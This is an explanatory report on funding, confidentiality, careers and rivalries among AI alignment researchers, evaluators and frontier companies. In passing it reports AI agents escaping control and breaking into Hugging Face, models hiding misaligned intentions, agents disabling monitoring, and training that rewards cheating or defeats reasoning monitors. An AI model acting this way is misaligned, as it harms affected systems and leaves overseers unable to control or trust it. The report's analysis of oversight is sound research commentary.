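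The promise not to train on the problems didn't satisfy everyone, because a company can benefit from a test without training on it. Suppose OpenAI tries 50 small changes to its training method, runs each resulting model on FrontierMath, and keeps the changes that raise the score. The problems would have helped OpenAI make its models better at mathematics, even though no model had trained on them. If Epoch had kept the test to itself and graded only finished models, OpenAI would have learned how well its models did but not which of the 50 changes had helped. One critic in the discussion called the arrangement a betrayal of mathematicians who thought they were helping to make AI safer. Another commenter agreed that Epoch had made a mistake, but guessed that informing the world about AI's progress was worth speeding up that progress somewhat. A contributor doubted that even a written promise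 would help, since nobody outside OpenAI could check whether the company had kept it.

Epoch promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly. It also began contacting the mathematicians individually. It continued to work with OpenAI, which commissioned a set of even harder problems.

Epoch's main funder was Open Philanthropy, not OpenAI, according to the TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *AI Benchmarking Organization Criticized for Waiting to Disclose Funding from OpenAI*. Epoch says it approached several potential funders before it made the agreement with OpenAI. One reader of Meemi's post estimated that the benchmark cost between $400,000 and $2 million. Even $2 million is only 0.5% of what Coefficient gave to AI safety the following year, so philanthropists could easily have paid for a version that no company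 owned.

### How do outside testers get paid?

METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research all work closely with frontier companies, and they have different policies on taking the companies' money.

METR doesn't accept money from AI companies. Its income comes from foundations, individual donors and government bodies, including a small contract with the European AI Office. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier companies, which rules out some of the richest potential donors in the field. Its earlier policy was less strict. *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, an appeal for donations, said METR was open to gifts from company employees other than senior decision-makers, provided those gifts made up less than half of its funding.

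METR accepts free use of AI companies' models. Its staff used about $400,000 of OpenAI's computing credits while investigating how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Credits can't pay salaries, but METR also uses them for research unrelated to any particular assessment, and a company could withdraw them.

Apollo Research thinks companies should pay for evaluations. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it says it wants AI testing to resemble larger, well-established industries and generally asks for a fair market price. It doesn't accept fees that depend on the result, or grants or investments from companies it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company can't take part in evaluating it. Even under these rules, a company can still hire a more lenient evaluator next time.

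In January 2026, Apollo announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. Apollo Research (2026) said that demand for its work was growing too quickly for a nonprofit to meet. It raised money from investors and set up a team to sell safety products, starting with tools that monitor AI coding agents. Apollo could therefore end up assessing a company it also hopes to sell software to. To protect its mission, Apollo reserved one of its three board seats for an independent director who may put that mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher and critic.

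Redwood Research is still a nonprofit. It describes its advice to companies, including Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as consulting, but doesn't say on its home page whether they pay for it. This work hasn't stopped Redwood from publicizing concerns about AI companies. It and Anthropic published evidence that Claude sometimes hides misaligned intentions. Redwood has also complained that it can't tell whether DeepMind deliberately trains on its models' written reasoning, and questioned how OpenAI handles agents that disable monitoring.

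*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that this whole line of work gives people the wrong incentives. It says that testing is useless without laws that require companies to act on the results, and that testers sometimes have reason to side with the companies against such laws. A tester that relies on a company's goodwill might well hesitate to support rules the company opposes. But compulsory testing would bring Apollo more customers, which could give it a financial reason to support such rules. In September 2026 Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, told the US Senate that the tools for detecting misaligned AI were getting worse.

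### What can testers publish?

METR has gained more freedom to publish since it began. It did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under nondisclosure agreements and had no right to share its findings outside the companies. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says these early pilots should not be called audits. METR also lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation.

In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. METR was studying whether AI agents inside the companies could start running without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR did not need the companies' approval for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), although it had needed such approval for some earlier evaluations. But the companies could remove or anonymise their own confidential information, and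 any company could withdraw without the public finding out if it had not yet approved any of that information for release. METR mentioned redactions only if it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

METR disclosed how its need for good relationships with the companies had affected the report. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. A careful scientist would leave out weak, irrelevant claims about anyone, so those omissions don't necessarily show bias. Avoiding comparisons is more worrying, because customers, legislators and job seekers might want to know which company is the most careless.

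OpenAI kept more control over the Hugging Face investigation. It chose the questions and the dates, and excluded its own response and a later break-in to its systems. It could also remove confidential information from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The private report included more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one, so the investigators paraphrased others. They also changed some of the emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented.

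The investigators admitted they had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. That worry gave them a reason to be gentle with OpenAI, though it is also a legitimate public concern. They stood by their conclusions and reported that OpenAI had twice invited them back to give them more data or answer questions about it. One reader of the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, blamed OpenAI alone for the "extremely restrictive terms". The reader wanted companies to give investigators the sort of access American transport investigators get after a crash, and thought the law might have to require it.

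METR refuses company money, but it still depends on AI companies. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* observes that METR can test unreleased models only because companies choose to let it. If a donor dislikes a report, METR can find another donor, but only OpenAI can provide OpenAI's unreleased models.

### How confidentiality affects the testers

Access also limits what testers can tell other researchers. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. When a company gives METR access to an unreleased model, METR gives the model a code name such as "playful-panda", and only the people evaluating it may see its answers. They use the code name even with people who already know which model it is. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews.

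METR staff must not even confirm that they lack access to a particular model, because a series of such answers would reveal which ones they have. They may discuss published comparisons between companies' models, but METR asks them not to make sweeping remarks outside official communications, such as that no company is close to a certain ability. So a METR researcher who has seen the most advanced models may have to be more guarded in conversation than someone who has only read about them.

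Much of this protects METR from leaking things by accident, and companies would be foolish to share unreleased models with a tester that didn't keep information confidential. Testers also keep some of their own research secret. Apollo gives every new project its highest level of privacy until someone makes a case for lowering it, because some of its research could be dangerous if misused. This is close to the policy MIRI adopted in 2018 without any company's involvement.

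### The prospect of a job

Independent organisations compete with frontier companies for researchers. Barnes wrote that METR has to hire people who might otherwise work at the companies, because the companies' safety arguments increasingly depend on technical details of how they train their models. Finding such people was METR's main constraint, and "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies made it harder. Redwood's leaders seriously considered closing the organisation and joining AI companies after finishing their first major paper on AI control, which is about using AI safely even if it is trying to subvert its developers.

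Anthropic recruits through a fellowship for outside researchers. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* reports that the stipend is $2,100 a week (about $109,000 a year) and that Anthropic hires more than 40 per cent of the fellows full-time. Fellows who want a job there therefore have good reason to choose projects that Anthropic's researchers will admire, and to hesitate before publicly arguing that the company should shut down.

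Any overlap between what fellows and Anthropic's own staff study could have an innocent explanation. People apply to work with researchers whose interests they already share, and those researchers are best able to teach the subjects they work on themselves. Nobody seems to have compared what people publish before they apply with what they publish after a company hires or rejects them, which could show whether the hope of a job changes their work.

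People also move from funders to companies. When an Open Philanthropy employee announced a move to Anthropic in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a commenter asked why someone who would help evaluate Claude's character was comfortable accepting shares in the company. The commenter thought such a person should make sure they wouldn't lose a fortune by concluding that a model was unsafe to release. Anthropic could pay its safety staff the same amount in cash. If it paid them less, some of them might switch to making models more powerful.

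These job moves can also help people share knowledge. A former company employee at METR knows what to ask for, and one of Coefficient's grantmakers for technical research used to work at Apollo. But researchers have reasons to stay on good terms with a company they are testing if they might one day want a job there, and with a former colleague if they might one day want a grant from them.

### Did money push researchers into interpretability?

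Mechanistic interpretability has become very popular among new alignment researchers. According to Transformer, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest "misguided" and attributed it to "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers".

Some academics who study language models have a different complaint. They told Transformer's reporter or wrote elsewhere that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability often ignore the usual conferences and reinvent existing methods. Many of these academics have nevertheless started working on the subject themselves. In a 2024 paper, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe attributed this partly to students' need for advisors and funders' need for grant recipients.

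Anthropic's leaders favour interpretability, and it is one of the main subjects of the companies' published safety research. At least two of Coefficient's technical grantmakers have a background in interpretability or a closely related field. So a student could reasonably conclude that working on interpretability was a good way to get a grant or a job.

The available grant figures don't support Hendrycks very well, however. Longterm Wiki, citing an analysis posted on LessWrong, reports that Open Philanthropy made $28 million in technical safety grants in 2024 and that 68 per cent of this went to evaluations and benchmarks, leaving about $9 million for interpretability and everything else. If the field's main funder was pushing people towards any subject that year, it was evaluation. But the figures cover only one year, and researchers may have chosen interpretability because of earlier grants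 or Anthropic's example.

Frontier companies don't all agree about interpretability. Google DeepMind announced in late 2025 that it was pulling back from some of its work on the subject. Students also have their own reasons to choose interpretability. They can study a small open model without a company's permission or a large computing budget, and they enjoy finding out how a mysterious object works. Whether too many people chose the field depends on what they would have done instead. If they would otherwise have taken jobs improving chatbots, the growth of interpretability may have been good for alignment research even if much of the work turns out not to be useful.

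### The effects of having one main funder

A field can become conformist even without company influence if its funding depends on one funder's judgement. Suppose an unusual project has a 30 per cent chance of convincing any particular funder. If five funders judge it independently, the chance that at least one supports it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent. If only one funder has money, or the other four copy its judgement, the chance is still 30 per cent. Good projects can therefore go unfunded even when the main funder is unbiased and reasonable, because no other funder corrects its ordinary mistakes.

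Some alignment organizations already depended heavily on a few funders before ChatGPT. By July 2022, Redwood had received more than $9.4 million from Open Philanthropy and nearly $1.3 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to the forum page *Redwood Research*. MIRI also depended heavily on Open Philanthropy. Both funders remain important. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient (formerly Open Philanthropy), Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the nonprofit's principal supporters.

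Social ties make it harder for funders to judge independently. Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, founded the organisation where METR began and is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient. Sources who spoke to the magazine Transformer generally thought that people handled such conflicts in good faith, but the magazine warned that a small circle of funders and researchers can mistake groupthink for truth. Coefficient is Transformer's main funder, so it is willing to fund criticism of itself. It also supported alignment research early on, and without its money there might have been far fewer independent organisations.

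The bulletin's estimates suggest that Coefficient will become less dominant in 2026. Part of the change comes from the OpenAI Foundation, which previously gave nothing and now accounts for about a seventh of the expected total. Anthropic's founders and employees could soon give much more. A researcher with an unpopular proposal will then have more funders to try, but more of them will owe their wealth to an AI company.

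## Which camps have formed, and what do they disagree about?

Many alignment researchers think advanced AI could kill everyone, and many of them work for the companies building it. They have argued for years about whether working there makes sense. In September 2026 the argument moved from the forums into the newspapers, after a researcher at Anthropic quit.

### Should people who fear AI work at a frontier company?

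Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years in capabilities research, working on how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026), he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought that many people at OpenAI hadn't absorbed what was at stake, and that people at Anthropic had but were racing anyway because they believed nobody else would be as careful.

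According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon left Anthropic after only four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested, though he still had shares in OpenAI. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead, but he objected to where the race would lead, because people under competitive pressure start to cut corners.

Evan Hubinger, who now leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as putting the chance of that outcome above 10 per cent within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. In a follow-up that Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026) reproduces, he added that the risk from present models was low and that he was worried about AI systems that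 build better ones. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees are more concerned.

Hubinger and Marks did not resign. They seem to agree with Coxon about most of the danger but to disagree about what a worried person should do.

A month later Yoshua Bengio (2026) published an open letter in Transformer to the researchers he had trained and those who had trained on his work. He asked those who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. He argued that safety teams weren't slowing the race enough, partly because their work can conflict with the company's main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejected the claim that America has to beat China, and each company's claim that only it would use the technology morally. Bengio admitted that insiders have far more information and resources than anyone else. He was also recruiting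 for his nonprofit, LawZero. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it, and he wrote that it lacked time and people.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic in November 2025, explained his move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He thinks AI has a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future, and that a wiser world would not let any company build superintelligence with today's knowledge. He still joined, to help write the document that sets out how Claude should behave, partly because he thought a frontier company could do some useful things better than outsiders, such as sharing credible evidence of danger or showing other companies how to test for it. He expected Anthropic to do more of this than its competitors, and thought the benefit probably outweighed the harm Anthropic did by adding to the AI race.

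Carlsmith also considered the view that people worried about AI should work on slowing it down, which is easier from outside the labs. He agreed that slowing down matters a lot. But many plans for a slowdown aim to gain time, and somebody has to use that time to learn how to make AI safe. He added that he did not need Anthropic to be good for the world overall, as long as his own work there was.

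Anthropic already employs a large share of the people who worry most about AI, which encourages groupthink and may discourage criticism of the company. Carlsmith conceded that he was making this worse by joining. He also worried about being able to write freely. He and Anthropic agreed that he would need its approval only for writing about his work there, and he said he would see writing much less than he wanted to as a strong reason to leave.

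### What does leaving achieve?

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes colleagues who felt trapped between stopping, which would let less conscientious people take their place, and continuing, which might mean taking part in enormous harm.

The replacement argument is a better reason for some people to stay than for others. If a company can easily replace a capabilities researcher, that person's resignation will hardly slow it down, but staying doesn't make anyone safer either. An alignment researcher who is hard to replace takes some protection away by leaving, and also has the most influence over the company because it doesn't want to lose them.

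Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, wants staff to use that influence by objecting loudly inside their companies and sometimes quitting. He argues that companies are scared that their employees will come to see them as "the bad guys", since this would make it harder to hire and keep people. Occasional resignations probably make the internal objections more effective, because managers have little reason to fear losing staff if nobody ever quits. Wiblin encouraged Anthropic's staff to oppose a federal AI bill that the company had been circulating privately. Under the bill, he says, the government could have stopped a company from training a model only by going to one court in Washington, and each order would have expired after 45 days.

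Benton joined METR to keep working on the companies from outside. He doubted that politicians would slow AI down while the public couldn't see what was happening in frontier AI development, and he wanted to show that independent checks were possible. But he will still depend on the companies' cooperation, because METR sees unreleased models only when they allow it.

It is hard to tell whether the people who stay at a lab influence it much. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, listed reasons he doubted Anthropic's commitment to safety. The list, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, includes the company's decision to drop its promise to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance about the risks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered that the company had made sacrifices by supporting SB 53, delaying its Mythos model and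 refusing to sell to firms based in China. These decisions show that Anthropic sometimes gives up money for its principles, but the founders might have made them without any pressure from staff. A record of decisions that the company changed after its safety researchers objected would be better evidence of their influence.

In an interview quoted in the discussion of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, gave his personal view on a whole company dropping out of the AI race. If an AI showed clear signs of wanting to take over and could do unlimited harm, he would want no part in it. In less clear cases, the decision would depend on how others reacted. A pause might persuade governments to regulate and other companies to stop too, or people might laugh at the "crazy safety doomers" and keep racing.

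Coxon's resignation is a small piece of evidence about that. His post had more than 115 million views by the next day. In *They fired him because he refused to help AI capabilities*, a LessWrong discussion, one commenter thought that going public had probably been more useful than telling only coworkers the same things. Another pointed out that Coxon had timed his announcement to coincide with a Wall Street Journal article. Someone who quits on impulse is unlikely to get as much attention, and attention alone is far from enough to get a law passed.

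People also resign for reasons that have little to do with alignment. Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* describes two departures in one week of February 2026. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plans to explore advertising in ChatGPT, which she feared would give the company reasons to manipulate its users. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards, wrote that "the world is in peril" and suggested that it was hard to ensure the organisation's values guided its actions. Only Sharma's letter said much about extreme risks, and it was quite vague.

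The debate began before this wave of resignations. The forum post *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* had already criticised 80,000 Hours for listing jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic under AI safety. Its author had complained to the charity's staff that OpenAI's push to build larger models had led Google and others to compete, and that nobody was warning applicants about this.

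### Does company alignment work address the hard problem?

Alignment researchers disagreed about what the hard problem was before most of them worked for companies. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson about how suddenly AI would become powerful. Yudkowsky expected a very fast change. Paul Christiano later argued that the change would be slower, and that researchers should work on aligning "prosaic" AI, meaning advanced AI built without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. Some MIRI researchers replied that aligning such a system was probably infeasible, and that people needed to understand intelligence much better first.

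So far, AI has developed more as Christiano expected, but that doesn't settle whether prosaic systems can be aligned. This question divides people who think company research is making progress from those who think it mostly produces better chatbots.

In *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026), Richard Ngo, who worked on safety at DeepMind and then joined OpenAI, made a detailed case against the companies' work. He argues that alignment researchers did so much to advance capabilities that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research has lost most of its meaning.

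One of Ngo's examples is WebGPT, which let a language model browse the internet. In 2021 John Schulman, who led the project at OpenAI, gave reasons to think of it as an alignment project, roughly that a model would be more honest if it could look things up. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined. OpenAI later reused much of the code in ChatGPT, which a member of the team described to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

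DeepMind had paid fairly little attention to language models until Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher, arrived from OpenAI. In 2020 Irving and a colleague began work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. Irving then led development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback. Ngo considers Sparrow important for what became Gemini. In its first paper, Anthropic described building a helpful, honest and harmless assistant as tackling alignment directly. Ngo objects that no such assistant existed to be aligned, so Anthropic had to invent one.

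Researchers often justified this kind of work by citing the risk of an "overhang". If people leave easy improvements unused, somebody may later make them all at once, and AI will suddenly become more powerful. On this view, making some of the improvements now is safer. Christiano used a similar argument when he estimated that speeding up AI by a day now would slow it by half a day later.

Ngo replies that everybody applied the argument to their own part of AI and assumed that something else would hold progress back. Some people defended faster progress on algorithms by arguing that chip supply would limit AI later. Sam Altman made that argument too, and then Ngo heard about Altman's plans to raise enormous sums for new chip factories. If people speed up every input, nothing is left to slow AI down later, and they will regain very little of Christiano's half day.

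The history in *What just happened?* is good evidence that people who cared about alignment helped build the first successful chatbots, but weaker evidence about their motives. For example, some researchers had argued that language models were safer than systems trained by reinforcement learning, and then used reinforcement learning on their language models. Ngo thinks this suggests the original argument was insincere. But someone could honestly believe that a language model with a little reinforcement learning is safer than an agent that learned everything that way. Ngo also admits to not being confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world.

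Company researchers have two main answers. The first, from Christiano, is that people had to build the simple version of training on human feedback before they could study how it fails and develop something better. Ngo replies that researchers mostly never developed the better method, and that Anthropic instead had AI do more and more of the judging.

The other answer is that AI will do much of the remaining research. According to Nolan, executives at both OpenAI and Anthropic hope that more powerful models will work out how to make their successors safe. Carlsmith has spent much of a year writing up what he considers the most promising such plan, and still thinks it is nowhere near good enough. He says people would be relying on AI systems that they barely understand and that might be trying to undermine them, and would struggle to check the systems' work. Ngo adds that a model that is better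 at alignment research will also be better at capabilities research. This is probably true of running experiments and writing code, and companies would need to show that they can improve the parts of alignment research that don't overlap with capabilities research.

Ngo does see value in some of the companies' work, and calls Anthropic's early interpretability research "very cool" and scientifically valuable. His criticism also fits poorly with the experiments in which Hubinger and others deliberately give a model bad aims, since a model with a hidden goal of saying "paperclip" would make a poor product.

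One commenter, from a small research group called ACS, described the drawbacks of avoiding work that advances capabilities. At a retreat in early 2023, the group discussed how much better language models would work if they had space to write out their thinking. It published nothing about this because the idea would obviously advance capabilities. The group got almost no credit for its restraint and had trouble raising money and keeping staff. If this is common, the field will fill up with researchers who don't hold back such ideas, even if nobody changes their mind.

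Mowshowitz thinks opinions of Anthropic depend on how hard people believe the problem is. The company's approach could work if alignment mainly requires careful people and excellent engineering, but if it requires more, things look "rather grim for everyone". This is why the two sides can disagree about the value of the same experiment. Making Claude behave better in tests is progress on an easier version of the problem, but it is little evidence of how a system cleverer than its testers would behave.

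### OpenAI and Anthropic

The rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic began as a disagreement among colleagues. Scripps News reports that Anthropic's founders cited concerns about OpenAI's governance when they left. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei denied the common claims that they also objected to Microsoft's investment or to selling AI at all. He said that he had helped commercialise GPT-3 himself, that they disagreed about how to do it, and that starting a company was more productive than continuing to argue with somebody else's vision.

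Ngo finds it ironic that Amodei now gives competition as a reason for Anthropic to race, because Ngo thinks Amodei helped create that competition by racing on OpenAI's behalf. At OpenAI, Amodei led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 processors, partly on the grounds that safety research needed more capable models.

Anthropic had an early version of Claude before ChatGPT came out and chose not to release it first, a decision that even Ngo praises. The decision also caused a quarrel on OpenAI's board. In October 2023 Helen Toner, an OpenAI director and Georgetown University researcher, published *Decoding Intentions* with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels. The paper was about costly signals, actions that make a promise believable because they require a sacrifice that someone who didn't mean it would be unwilling to make. Anthropic's delay was one example, since the company gave up the chance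 to be first. The paper contrasted this with the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release seemed to have encouraged elsewhere.

Altman complained to Toner and told colleagues in an email that the paper could harm OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. He thought any criticism from a director carried a lot of weight. Toner defended the paper as academic analysis. Both had a point. Directors of most companies don't publicly praise a competitor at their own company's expense, but Toner sat on the board of a nonprofit whose stated duty was to humanity.

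The board dismissed Altman on 17 November, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within days, and Toner left the board. Toner later said that after the paper came out, Altman lied to other directors to try to remove her. The quarrel clearly damaged their relationship, but the directors had other complaints about Altman, and it would be wrong to say they dismissed him over the paper. The quarrel did show that someone running a company could see it as disloyal when a researcher compared the company's conduct on safety with another's, even though such comparisons are ordinary research.

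Two well-known researchers moved to Anthropic in 2024. One was Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI in May, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. He joined Anthropic later that month. Fortune (2024) called the company the main beneficiary of AI workers' worries about reckless employers, and noted that Leike wasn't the first leader to make the move.

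John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, followed in August. He said he wanted to concentrate on alignment and do more technical work himself, and he stressed that OpenAI's leaders had supported alignment research. He left Anthropic about six months later for a new company. Unlike Leike, Schulman had not left OpenAI in protest, by his own account, so the number of people who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic is a poor measure of how many were unhappy with OpenAI's approach to safety.

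Distrust of competitors, whether or not it is justified, also gives people a reason to keep going, because it makes it easier to believe that their own company must win. Marks wrote that companies continue partly because they fear "less responsible" rivals. Coxon told Axios that he had sometimes noticed "excessive paranoia" at Anthropic about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead.

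### Present harms and future ones

Safety researchers and ethics researchers rarely write papers together, and they disagree partly about what deserves attention. Many ethics researchers argue that talk of extinction distracts governments from harms people already suffer, such as surveillance and the exploitation of workers. They also argue that it makes AI companies' products sound more impressive than they are.

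Parmy Olson made a version of this argument after Coxon resigned, in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?* (Olson). She wrote that it makes more sense to worry about cybersecurity, privacy and people's ability to think for themselves than about extinction, when its probability and path are so uncertain. She quoted the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who once compared such worries to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

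Safety researchers answer that uncertainty isn't a reason to ignore a risk this large, and that it will be too late to prepare once the danger is obvious. Bengio, who has worked on both kinds of problem, told the journalist Garrison Lovely in an interview described in Lovely's newsletter that ethics versus safety is a false choice. Society as a whole can work on both, but a funder with one grant to give or a legislator with one bill to pass still has to choose. Some measures, though, would help both groups, such as letting outsiders inspect companies' systems.

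Recent events have made the distinction between present harms and loss of control less clear. OpenAI's agents escaped the company's control and harmed Hugging Face by breaking into it. Olson can cite the break-in as a reason to worry about cybersecurity today, and Hubinger as a warning about superintelligence.

This dispute predates the race that followed ChatGPT. Ng made the remark about Mars in 2015, before OpenAI existed. Alignment research grew out of speculation about machines far more capable than people, while much of the work on bias came from people studying how banks, courts and employers were already using software. The two groups had different teachers, read different books and worried about different things.

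Ethics researchers had their own reason to distrust company review well before alignment researchers were complaining about it. In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, wrote a paper with colleagues about the dangers of large language models, including biased text and environmental harm. Google asked her to withdraw it or remove its employees' names. Gebru says Google then fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. This was more than four years before the Financial Times reported stricter publication rules at DeepMind.

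After ChatGPT came out, the two groups argued more publicly. In March 2023 an open letter asked companies to pause the training of more powerful AI for six months. Gebru and her co-authors replied that the letter focused on imaginary future minds and ignored the companies that were harming people now. The two groups remained divided even though both wanted to restrain the same companies.

Some alignment researchers have the opposite complaint, that companies now present work on offensive or biased answers as alignment. Ngo argues that "harmless" in Anthropic's early papers mainly meant politically acceptable, and that this let companies control what their models say in the name of safety. An ethics researcher could reply that a biased model hurts people whatever their politics.

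### Do employers shape opinions, or do people choose employers who agree with them?

Coxon found that people at Anthropic took the danger more seriously than people at OpenAI. Anthropic might have taught its staff to think that way or attracted people who already did.

There is good evidence that people choose employers who share their views. As a MIRI intern in 2018, Hubinger was writing about how AI could acquire unintended aims. Benton, whom he managed, notes that Hubinger was working on these problems long before there was money in language models. Carlsmith had published his main opinions about AI before he joined Anthropic. Leike criticised OpenAI before he left it for a company with a better reputation for safety.

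Employers may still influence what people do about their beliefs, or what they are willing to say. Ngo could find no criticism of OpenAI in Christiano's public writing from his time there. Ngo also discovered that he himself had once voted down a forum post about the alignment community's reluctance to criticise AI companies, and thinks he did so because he feared alienating OpenAI. He says that he joined OpenAI largely for prestige and that working there can warp people's reasoning further, so in his case both explanations may be true.

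An Anthropic employee in the discussion of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* thought that shares in the company hardly affected their judgement. They considered other pressures much stronger, including their social circle, a stable and prestigious job, and the pleasure of knowing what outsiders don't. Another commenter replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. If the employee is right, paying safety staff entirely in cash would remove only a small part of the pressure on their judgement.

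The same concern came up in September 2026 when, according to the OpenAI Foundation, Christiano joined the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. A director may be able to do more for safety than any researcher on the staff. But in the comments on *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, a former affiliate of the company wrote that ties to OpenAI had led safety researchers, including Christiano and the writer, to behave "in low-integrity ways". One reader suggested cutting ties with Constellation, a Berkeley research centre where Christiano's ideas had been influential, though another doubted that they still were.

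Love of the work can distort people's thinking, as a company job can. Bengio wrote in his letter that for years he had believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved, and he was a university professor at the time.

Surveys don't yet help much. Nolan cites one from 2022 in which the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5 per cent, or 10 per cent when asked about losing control of AI. Nolan calls this close to Hubinger's estimate, but Hubinger was talking about the next ten years and the survey set no time limit. Most of those researchers also didn't work on alignment. In 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent two questions about such risks to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, at companies and elsewhere, and 44 replied. A one-time survey can show that employees of two organisations disagree, but not why.

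Finding out would require asking researchers the same questions before they take a job, a year or two into it, and after they leave. Including people who turned down an offer from the same company would help, since they probably started with similar skills and interests. Differences between the two groups should be present on the first day if people choose employers who agree with them, and should grow if employers change people's minds. The survey should also ask separately how dangerous people think AI is and whether they think their own company should stop, because Hubinger's example suggests that a job may affect the second answer without affecting the first.

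The survey would need to track people who quit. Suppose 100 researchers join a company, and 40 of them think it should pause. Over two years, 20 of those 40 resign and everyone else stays. Support for a pause among the remaining staff falls from 40 per cent to 25 per cent (20 out of 80), so it looks as if the company has won people over, although nobody has changed their mind. Marks's observation that senior staff are the most worried has the same weakness. They may have become more worried as they learned more, or Anthropic may have hired its most worried people first.

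## Where do researchers at rival companies still work together?

Competition has not stopped researchers at rival AI companies from writing papers together, testing one another's models and signing the same public statements. Ideas pass between the companies fairly easily, but access to models is more limited. Companies have let a rival test models that were already on sale, whereas the known cases of access to unreleased models and internal records mostly involve outside assessors.

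### Joint papers

In July 2025, more than 40 researchers published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper about reading what models write while they reason. The researchers worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, and at METR, Apollo Research, Redwood Research, the UK's AI Security Institute and several universities. Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever endorsed the paper.

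The paper argued that reading a model's reasoning is a valuable but incomplete safeguard. Developers could lose it by adopting new designs, or destroy it by accident, for instance by training models until their reasoning looks innocent. The paper asked frontier companies to measure how monitorable their models are, publish the results, and consider them when deciding what to train and release. It asked other researchers to find out what makes reasoning readable. It didn't ask any company to promise that its models' reasoning would stay readable or to reveal how it trained them, which must have made it easier for staff to sign.

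Korbak, Balesni and Wang co-wrote the paper when none of them worked at a frontier company. OpenAI later hired all three and dismissed them in October 2026. Pachocki and Greenblatt were also co-authors, so people who later took different sides in that dispute had made the same requests a year earlier.

A more technical collaboration, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, came out on 3 December 2026. Reinforcement learning makes a model repeat whatever earned a high score, which is sometimes cheating. The paper introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in training make a trait such as cheating more common. The framework is meant to replace verbal arguments with testable quantities. One prediction is that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward for its own sake.

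Four of the seven authors work at Apollo, and one each at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood. That makes 21 pairs of co-authors, 15 of them with different employers, but only one pair, from OpenAI and Anthropic, connects two frontier companies. A note in the paper attributes the research agenda and broader judgements to the Apollo authors, and not necessarily to the others or their institutions. A company can let one employee contribute to a paper like this without committing itself to anything.

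Both papers had first authors who worked outside the frontier companies. An independent organisation is a convenient host for such work because nobody at OpenAI has to join an Anthropic project, or vice versa.

### Testing each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own internal safety tests on each other's models. They exchanged results before publishing, to avoid major misunderstandings, and released parallel reports on 27 August. In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) explained that companies do much of the work on alignment tests internally and publish it late or never, which creates blind spots. Carlini, one of the eight authors, had left Google DeepMind over its publication rules a few months earlier.

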